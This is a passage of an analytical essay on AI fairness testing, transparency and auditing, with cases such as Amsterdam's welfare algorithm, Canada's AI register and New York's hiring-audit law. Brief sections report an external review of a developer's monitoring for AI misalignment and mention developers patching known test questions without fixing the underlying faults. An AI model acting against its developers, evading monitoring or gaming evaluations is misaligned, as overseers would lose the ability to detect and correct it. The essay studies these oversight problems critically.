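One imagined case is enough to refute the claim that any system that meets these criteria is acceptable. It does not show that the criteria are useless for a system with a legitimate purpose, or that many researchers believe the claim. The satire is also a weaker criticism of accountability than of fairness and transparency. The company hears the appeals against itself, and no court or regulator can stop the killing, so the system has hardly any accountability by Bovens's definition.

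A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar joke about pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the differing values of communities. In it, a model kills members of each group at the rate their community prefers. Hong, Eiger and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not consider all alignment work evil, but they argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if the resulting systems can still do harm.

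### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, with which it tried to build a fair welfare algorithm. The same year, the Dutch public learned of an algorithm behind false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated together.

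When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

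The city applied nearly every safeguard that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, trained caseworkers not to trust it too much, and left every final decision to a person.

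The Participation Council, a clients' council whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment and later credited the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, without mentioning that the council had asked it to stop.

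#### Choosing a measure

The city then had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model. "Wrongly flagged" here means the model flagged an application that did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
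| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates a similar distinction with prisons, where the share of prisoners who are innocent differs from the share of innocent people who are in prison.

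Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of baseless investigations evenly. This share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of applicants who needed no investigation. Dividing the share by the rate in each column puts that proportion at about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the false positive shares were equal, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would therefore be about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. When this proportion differs between groups, improving one fairness measure tends to worsen another.

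#### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

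To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in its training data to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. This made the model less likely to associate suspicion with characteristics common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others, which the city had not checked, had also grown.

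In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, where its flags now had consequences. (The register dates the pilot to April–July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.) The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

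Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess of flags but not the reversal. More than half of the applications in the training data had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%, so the threshold for a flag was probably too low. Some of the reversal may be chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors often treat a measured gap as exact when the groups are too small to support it. For example, if 800 men and 800 women had applied, the model might have wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

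The investigation's evidence also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. They could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall findings.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

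#### What the tests found and what they missed

Fairness testing did reveal the fault in Smart Check, and Amsterdam published the results and ended the project. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's tests also exposed bias among its caseworkers, which nobody had measured before. The city has gone back to relying on those caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than the staff it would replace.

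The defence has limits, because the pilot exposed real applicants to investigation before the city knew the result. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, observes that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. The test also did not stop the project by itself. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Groot Wassink later explained that parties on the council would rightly have criticised him for defending a pilot with enormous bias. The elected council gave him a reason to act on the standard that the test supplied.

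The clients' council raised a different objection, asking whether the city should screen every applicant to find the 3% who committed fraud. A perfect fairness score would not have resolved that. The chosen measure also weighs a wrongful flag that leads to a phone call the same as one that leads to a home visit by investigators. It cannot account for what the investigators read in the bank statements or what the neighbours concluded from the visit.

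### When the deployer cannot change the model

Amsterdam could at least retrain its model. Many public bodies buy systems from vendors who do not allow retraining, and can only adjust the scores the systems produce. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests six such adjustments on a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes, using 168,550 records from a college in Ontario. Advisers offer help to students the model predicts will fail, so a struggling student it predicts will succeed gets none.

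One method narrowed the gap between women and men in the share of struggling students it missed, from 15.5 to 10.3 percentage points, by missing more of both. The share missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. Two other methods assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one, so they favoured international students, whom the model already rated more highly than domestic students. With one of these methods, the share of struggling international students who would get no help rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

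McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the numbers on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that people live with persist or get worse. They studied one college and simulated the vendor's restrictions, so their result shows that these methods can fail but not how often they do. A tester could detect the problem with ordinary error counts by looking at each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups.

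### Wider notions of fairness

Many researchers think fairness involves more than error rates. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, distinguish three levels of unfairness. Speech-recognition software that makes more mistakes with some dialects is unfair at the level of the model. If a court relies on its transcripts, the unfairness extends to the system, which includes the people who use the output. At the level of society, many such decisions can together widen existing inequalities. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that the same gap in performance is morally worse in a society where the group it disadvantages suffers greater structural injustice.

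Structural fairness concerns the conditions in which people live, such as school funding or access to a hospital. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, show that researchers can measure it. They analysed about 54,000 breast-screening records from an American healthcare system that applied one guideline everywhere. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in rich areas. A test that compared only races or sexes would not detect this gap. When a simulation gave women in poor areas the same screening ages as women in rich areas, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings, though the researchers make no causal claim.

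Tang and colleagues propose a test called Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation or access to services instead of across races or sexes. The test could find the 20 evictions in the invented example if someone had recorded them. It would be less useful for the Afghan learners, because Tang and colleagues define a social determinant as a condition that people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institution, and the danger to a learner may come from one brother in the household.

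A structural test is still a comparison, so a system that harms rich and poor areas equally can pass it. The AI tutor that saves every learner's chats might pass for this reason. Selbst and colleagues understand fairness more broadly, to include the procedure by which people reach a decision and the chance to contest it. By that standard, a city that stops a claimant's payments without a hearing acts unfairly even if it treats every other claimant the same way. But a tester cannot detect the missing hearing by counting whom the software flagged and whom it cleared.

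## Whom does transparency help?

The mother whose payments stopped cannot ask for a hearing about her risk score if she does not know that software scored her. Transparency can give her that knowledge, but a letter explaining why the city stopped her payments would help her much more than a published description of the software.

### The model, its use and the decision

An organisation can disclose facts about a model, how it uses the model, or a single decision. Different people can act on each kind of disclosure.

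| What the disclosure covers | Example from the welfare case | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company publishes its error rates and the sources of its training data | Researchers, and cities deciding whether to buy the software |
| An organisation's use of the model | The city publishes whom it scores, with which records, and what officials do with the scores | Councillors, journalists, auditors and claimants' groups |
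| A single decision | The city tells the mother that an entry in the address register raised her score | The mother, her lawyer and a judge |

The mother needs an explanation of her own case to be able to point out that her former partner has moved out. That explanation would not show her whether other families had lost their payments because of the same register. A journalist could investigate that if the city published how it uses the software.

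Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, also distinguish information that operators "push" out without being asked from information that someone challenging a system has to "pull" from them. They treat transparency mainly as pushing information out. The city can push a description of its software to everyone, but the mother may have to pull the explanation of her score from an official, and she has to know enough to ask for it.

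All three disclosures can omit exposure, but an organisation is free to include it. The company could state what its software stores by default, the city could state who may read a claimant's file, and an official could tell the mother which neighbours the investigators questioned.

### Seeing a system and changing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithmic systems accountable. The most damaging is that disclosure may change nothing. It works through shame or pressure, so it fails if the organisation does not mind the publicity and nobody has the power to act. For example, data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare the alternatives. An Afghan learner who reads that an AI tutor stores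 her chats may have no safer tutor to switch to.

Another limit that Ananny and Crawford identify is that people can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves in its surroundings. They therefore recommend looking across the system, at the connections between software, institutions and people. This limit bears directly on context-specific harm, since inspecting an AI tutor's code would not reveal that a user's brother searches phones.

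Their argument is conceptual, and its examples show that transparency can fail but not how often. They accept that looking inside a system can provide insight and prompt further investigation, but they reject the belief that seeing a system is enough to govern it.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that disclosure produces accountability only if it reaches a critical and informed audience. Anyone could inspect the British government's 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, yet felt that people contested the results less because the model was open. These are the developers' impressions, and nobody compared the Calculator with a closed version, but they suggest that openness can earn trust without much scrutiny.

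Experts are also scarce, and they can share the developers' assumptions. The US Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2, a British pensions model, because it used the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to question that type. A critical audience for exposure would also need expertise that checking an error rate doesn't require, such as knowing what a relative might do after finding a user's chat.

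### A hundred questions for developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure by companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, with one point for each criterion met. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

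The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team introduced 55 new criteria, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted submitted a report, but only 7 of 23 did in 2025, which is a clearer sign of declining openness.

A few criteria concern exposure, including whether a company discloses how long it keeps data and when it deletes them, and whether it tells people that it trains models on their data. The retention criterion is one of five about usage. Companies earned 25% of the available points on these five, and six of the 13 companies, including Google and Meta, earned none. Even a complete retention policy might cover only the company's servers, so a learner would still have to find out for herself what remains on a shared phone.

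The index covers local harm less well. It awards points for usage statistics by region and for disclosing regional differences in a company's rules. No criterion specifically concerns advice that is safe in one place and dangerous in another, though a company could mention local dangers in its list of risks. Wan and colleagues also replaced earlier criteria on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and let users appeal. Users would have learned more about how to challenge a company from those disclosures than from the new statistics on how often it enforces its rules.

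The index can still help policymakers, journalists and business customers, who are among its intended readers. IBM's score also makes it harder for other companies to argue that a commercial developer cannot disclose this much.

### Canada's register

Public registers describe how organisations use AI. The Canadian government published its first federal register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the information in each entry about the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and staff discretion. One researcher did the first round of coding, and all four settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often they agreed. They studied the entries, not the systems, so an entry that omits staff training does not show that staff had none.

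About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Departments typically described what a system could do and how much work it would save. They rarely explained how they trained staff to interpret its output, and many did not mention that it could be wrong. They reported that 21.4% of the systems use personal information, but did not specify their data practices for another 24.4%, or about 100 systems.

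A traveller can learn something about her exposure from the register's entry for SSAName3, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. The entry shows that the tool uses 28 government collections of personal information, more than any other system listed, so she can discover that the agency searches many of its records at once. But it contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Without knowing whether a flag obliges an officer to stop her or is only a hint, she cannot tell what a mistaken match might do to her at the border.

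Someone applying for a study permit would learn less from the register. Immigration officials have used a tool called Chinook to process such applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. No system of that name appears in the register, so an applicant who has heard of Chinook cannot look it up. Das and colleagues could not determine whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name.

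Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". They have strong evidence of what the entries omit, but weaker evidence on whether people can contest decisions, which also depends on courts and complaints procedures that they did not examine. People can use a register to start a complaint if the entry gives enough detail to base one on. A law that requires a register can guarantee this only if it also prescribes what the entries must cover.

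### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI does to other people. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of these, they could compare what a company involved disclosed before and after the incident.

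A language model sorted the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 (a kappa of 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for warnings). In half of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. The result depended heavily on the type of harm:

- Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws.
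- They disclosed it for fewer than half of privacy incidents.
- They disclosed it for 2 of 64 incidents in the category that covers disinformation and surveillance.

Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this measure is lenient, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as disclosure. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

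In one incident, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk, so the study counts the incident as covered. The student had no reason to read a report for investors, and a general warning would not have shown what parts of the conversation the chatbot kept or what it might do to someone in the student's position. In about two-thirds of the incidents where the company had disclosed the risk of a safety failure, the warning named only the company itself as the potential victim.

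Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in these reports when someone can make them pay for it. This is a plausible interpretation rather than a finding, because they observed disclosures and not costs. If it is right, the risks to a learner in Afghanistan who cannot sue or complain to a regulator are among the last a company will disclose. The researchers propose that companies also disclose harms to others that cost the company nothing, or that public authorities fine companies for such harms.

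The study probably understates how much goes undisclosed. It leaves out companies that do not file with the commission. When the researchers collected their data, these included OpenAI, which they linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, which rarely includes cases like a brother finding a chat and taking away a phone.

### What outsiders could not find without disclosure

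Secrecy is still no better for the people at risk. An Afghan learner is in danger because the tutor saves her chats, which the provider knows, and her brother reads her phone, which she knows. Disclosure can warn her, or let a researcher who understands such households warn the provider. Without it, outsiders may have to guess what a company stores and may not know that it has users in places where studying is dangerous. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, but that still requires some facts from inside it.

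Even an incomplete disclosure gives outsiders something to check. Das and colleagues could notice Chinook's absence only because there was a register to search. Lighthouse Reports could not have shown that reweighting Amsterdam's welfare model had widened some gaps if the city had not agreed to run the journalists' tests.

There is also evidence that disclosure can change conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. They also cite an independent audit that made public the error gaps in AI companies' systems, which the companies then narrowed. Those harms could be counted, but nobody counts the learners whose relatives find a chat, so there is no figure to publish. A company could still disclose the default settings that make such discoveries likely.

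Publicity usually needs help from someone with power to be effective. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, a cost that readers of a privacy policy could not have imposed themselves.

### Who becomes visible

A company that publishes its retention policy reveals its own conduct, but publishing detailed figures on where people use its product, or handing over their chats, also reveals information about its users. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* describes this problem in Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts by relating each person's data to other people's. Outsiders would learn little from the algorithm without those data, but demanding them would violate users' privacy.

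Companies can exploit this difficulty by citing their users' privacy to protect themselves. But a provider does not have to identify any learner to disclose how long it keeps chats, who can read them and what dangers users have reported. Usage figures need more care. Researchers may find a national count useful, but publishing the count for one small town may help the police find the learners.

Ananny and Crawford borrow a distinction from the accounting scholar David Heald. Transparency "downwards" lets the ruled observe their rulers, and transparency "upwards" lets superiors observe their subordinates. For example, eighteenth-century New York required enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people to carry lamps after dark unless a white person accompanied them. The lamps made them easier to watch and gave them no power to question the people watching.

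The consequences of revealing too much are just as unequal. A company that reveals too much about itself may lose a trade secret or face a lawsuit. But if it reveals too much about a learner, even through records it kept to prove its own good conduct, she may lose the phone she studies on or be punished at home.

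## What can an audit establish, and what does it miss?

An auditor can read records that a company could not safely publish, such as a learner's chats, and report the findings without identifying the learner. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a particular target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. Under this definition, auditors are independent if they did not build the system, even if they work for the company that did.

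An audit of the city's welfare software might go as follows:

1. The auditors choose a target, which could be the software alone or the whole process from the score to the suspended payment.
2. They set criteria, for example that the software must not wrongly flag more than 5% of innocent claimants in any group.
3. They obtain access to what they need, such as past cases, the code or the officials who use the scores.
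4. They test the target, perhaps by running the software on 5,000 old cases in which the city knows who committed fraud.
5. They report the results to the city, a regulator or the public.
6. The city responds by correcting the software, disputing the findings or doing nothing.

Such an audit can establish facts that no single claimant could. If outdated register entries caused 300 of the false flags, the auditors would find this fault, which the mother could only suspect from her own case. Their conclusions apply only to the version they tested, to cases like the ones they used, and to the criteria they chose. If they examined only the software, they would not learn that nobody phoned her before stopping the money.

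### Audits by a company's own staff

Raji and colleagues designed an audit for employees to carry out while their company is still developing a product. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One client wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

The audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm, and write a social impact assessment. In mapping, they interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures, a method borrowed from aerospace. They then collect the documents that describe the model and its training data. In testing, they try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on fixes with the engineers.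 They may also recommend abandoning the product. For the child abuse software, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the consultancy might cancel the project.

Such an audit can find context-specific harm. Even the photo booth turns out to exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. Employees can also look for these problems before anyone uses the product, and see training data and early versions that companies usually keep from outsiders.

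The weakness of an internal audit is that the company writes the principles used to judge its product. The auditors also report mainly to colleagues and share an interest in its success. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and regard internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks. They do not say how large a gap between groups a company may accept. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how such an audit would work but not whether a real company would cancel a profitable product because of one.

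### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audits published between 2018 and 2022 and examined the work of journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government agencies. They found that journalists' audits had the most impact. An investigation by The Markup, an American news outlet, helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups also changed practice, often by going to court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

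Academic audits rarely had such clear effects. About a third of those that examined a product, model or algorithm mentioned bias in the abstract, but only 14% mentioned accountability. Most focused on measuring a system and did little to find out what harm people had suffered or to press for a remedy. Audits that named a company and made specific demands were more likely to get a response.

The effects of commercial audits were mostly unclear. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools, and HireVue set the scope. It later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

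The comparison is rough because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia and could not see the effects of confidential audits. They conclude that an audit's goals, scope and communication matter more than who conducts it or when. Still, the successful cases bear on accountability because the auditors either had the backing of a forum, such as a court, or could embarrass the company in public.

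### What auditors are allowed to see

How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which would reveal different things about the AI tutor.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they might find out about an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | It recommends internet cafés to learners |
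| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | It nearly gave a dangerous answer in many other chats |
| White-box | Inspect the whole model and train it further | It has a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, data and details of how people use the product | It saves every chat by default |

Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. For example, auditors can test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics by telling it that they are conservative, then that they are liberal, and comparing the answers. If they find no difference, they may have asked the wrong questions. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors could check whether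 the model internally represents the user's politics at all. If they find no trace, they have stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander.

Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could lead to their models being leaked. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted connection or at the company's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades regulators and the public to stop asking questions. They did not compare real audits of the same system done with different levels of access, and some white-box methods are still experimental. Their case for access is still strong, because an auditor with more access can also run every black-box test.

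Outside-the-box access is the most useful kind for assessing exposure, because even a complete copy of the tutor's model would not show how long the company keeps chats.

### Auditing the most advanced models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR had much less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

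METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review corrects that impression, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot examine the examples.

More such audits are planned. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House announced the deadline to implement voluntary commitments it signed with the companies in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to apply.

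Birhane and colleagues would class these auditors as internal, because they work under contract to the companies they examine. Financial auditors also work under contract, but in the United States they must follow common professional standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest. The value of the new audits will depend on whether the auditors must follow similar standards and rules, and on whether they can publish findings unfavorable to the company.

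### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. They must also notify candidates ten business days in advance (*Pramana*, 2026).

The law's main calculation is the impact ratio. For tools that select or reject people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

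impact ratio = (selected ÷ assessed in the group) ÷ (selected ÷ assessed in the most selected group)

If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city requires these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

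The calculation reveals disparities that an employer might otherwise never check for. It is a narrow fairness test, though, because it does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure whether the tool picks capable people. For example, a tool that chose candidates at random would tend to have ratios close to 1.

The city's rules leave much to auditors and employers. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they require historical data, sometimes from other employers that use the same tool, but let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

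Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, hence the title. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. One possible reason is that employers with worse results decided they did not have to publish them.

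Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Candidates at these employers often do not know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

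The city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. The department may therefore catch more employers that post nothing, though it cannot penalise an employer under this law merely for a low ratio.

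### DNA software that met its standard

Probabilistic genotyping software shows that an audit can satisfy a written standard and still omit what a court needs to know. Forensic laboratories use the software when a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people. It compares two explanations of the sample and produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not

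A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. Before running the software, an analyst must estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

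Each laboratory must test the software itself before using it in casework. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these tests as audits and compare five of them, all of STRmix, with an American standard from 2020 called ASB 018. Where the standard was ambiguous, they chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. On that reading, all five audits complied. They nevertheless had serious gaps:

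- Two laboratories tested accuracy by giving the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know. When New York City's medical examiner used analysts' estimates instead, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in some of these the software failed to identify a true contributor.
- Three audits did not explicitly test mixtures of DNA from relatives. Laboratories often receive such mixtures, and the software is more likely to implicate the wrong person when family members share much of their DNA.
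- The Maryland State Police found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of other people. The laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected", without having set a limit in advance.
- None of the laboratories used the failures it found to restrict the types of sample on which analysts may use the software.

The missing restrictions matter most to a defendant. Judges in two federal cases excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. If a laboratory sets no such range, the defence cannot make that argument. Meanwhile, compliance with the standard can help the prosecution. Another federal court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

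Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do with very little testing. It also defines the system as software and hardware and leaves out the analyst, an example of the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

The study is small because the public repository held only five such reports, though the researchers expect that about 100 exist in the United States. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one contains a claim of compliance. The study therefore shows how little the standard can require, but not how often laboratories take advantage of that leniency.

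### What better audits would fix

Better auditing could fix many of these failures. Wider access would have let readers of Anthropic's report judge the monitoring themselves, or at least let more than one reviewer do so. If its audit had been independent, HireVue could not have set the scope. New York City could require employers to register every hiring tool they use, and penalise those that post no audit. The genotyping standard could require laboratories to state their acceptable error rates before testing and to name the samples on which they will not use the software.

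Audits would also improve if people could challenge the results after the report is published. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of a model's evaluations that would name any outside assessors and link to a form for challenges. Developers would publish deadlines for their replies. The paper includes summaries for three existing models, and those for OLMo 2 and Qwen3 list no outside risk assessment.

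None of these reforms would make an audit cover exposure if its criteria leave exposure out. Suppose all of New York's employers posted flawless audits by independent firms with complete access, and every impact ratio was 1. A candidate might still have to record a video interview in the shelter where she is hiding from a violent husband. If the recording shows the room and the employer keeps it, someone who sees it could work out where she lives. The auditor would count her only as a woman who was assessed and selected.

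An audit can also miss harms that depend on where a person lives. METR was looking for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, so it had no reason to check whether a chatbot advises Afghan women to use internet cafés. That is not a fault in METR's work, since every audit needs a limited question. But a company could truthfully announce that outside experts had reviewed its models, and an Afghan learner might take this to mean that someone had considered her situation.

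The genotyping case falls between the two kinds of failure. ASB 018 mentions shared DNA and degraded samples in its definitions, so it was already known that accuracy depends on such conditions. But it omits them from the list of sample characteristics that laboratories must cover. If a standard mentions a criterion without requiring it, the criterion may protect people no better than if it had been left out entirely.

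### Could auditors test for exposure?

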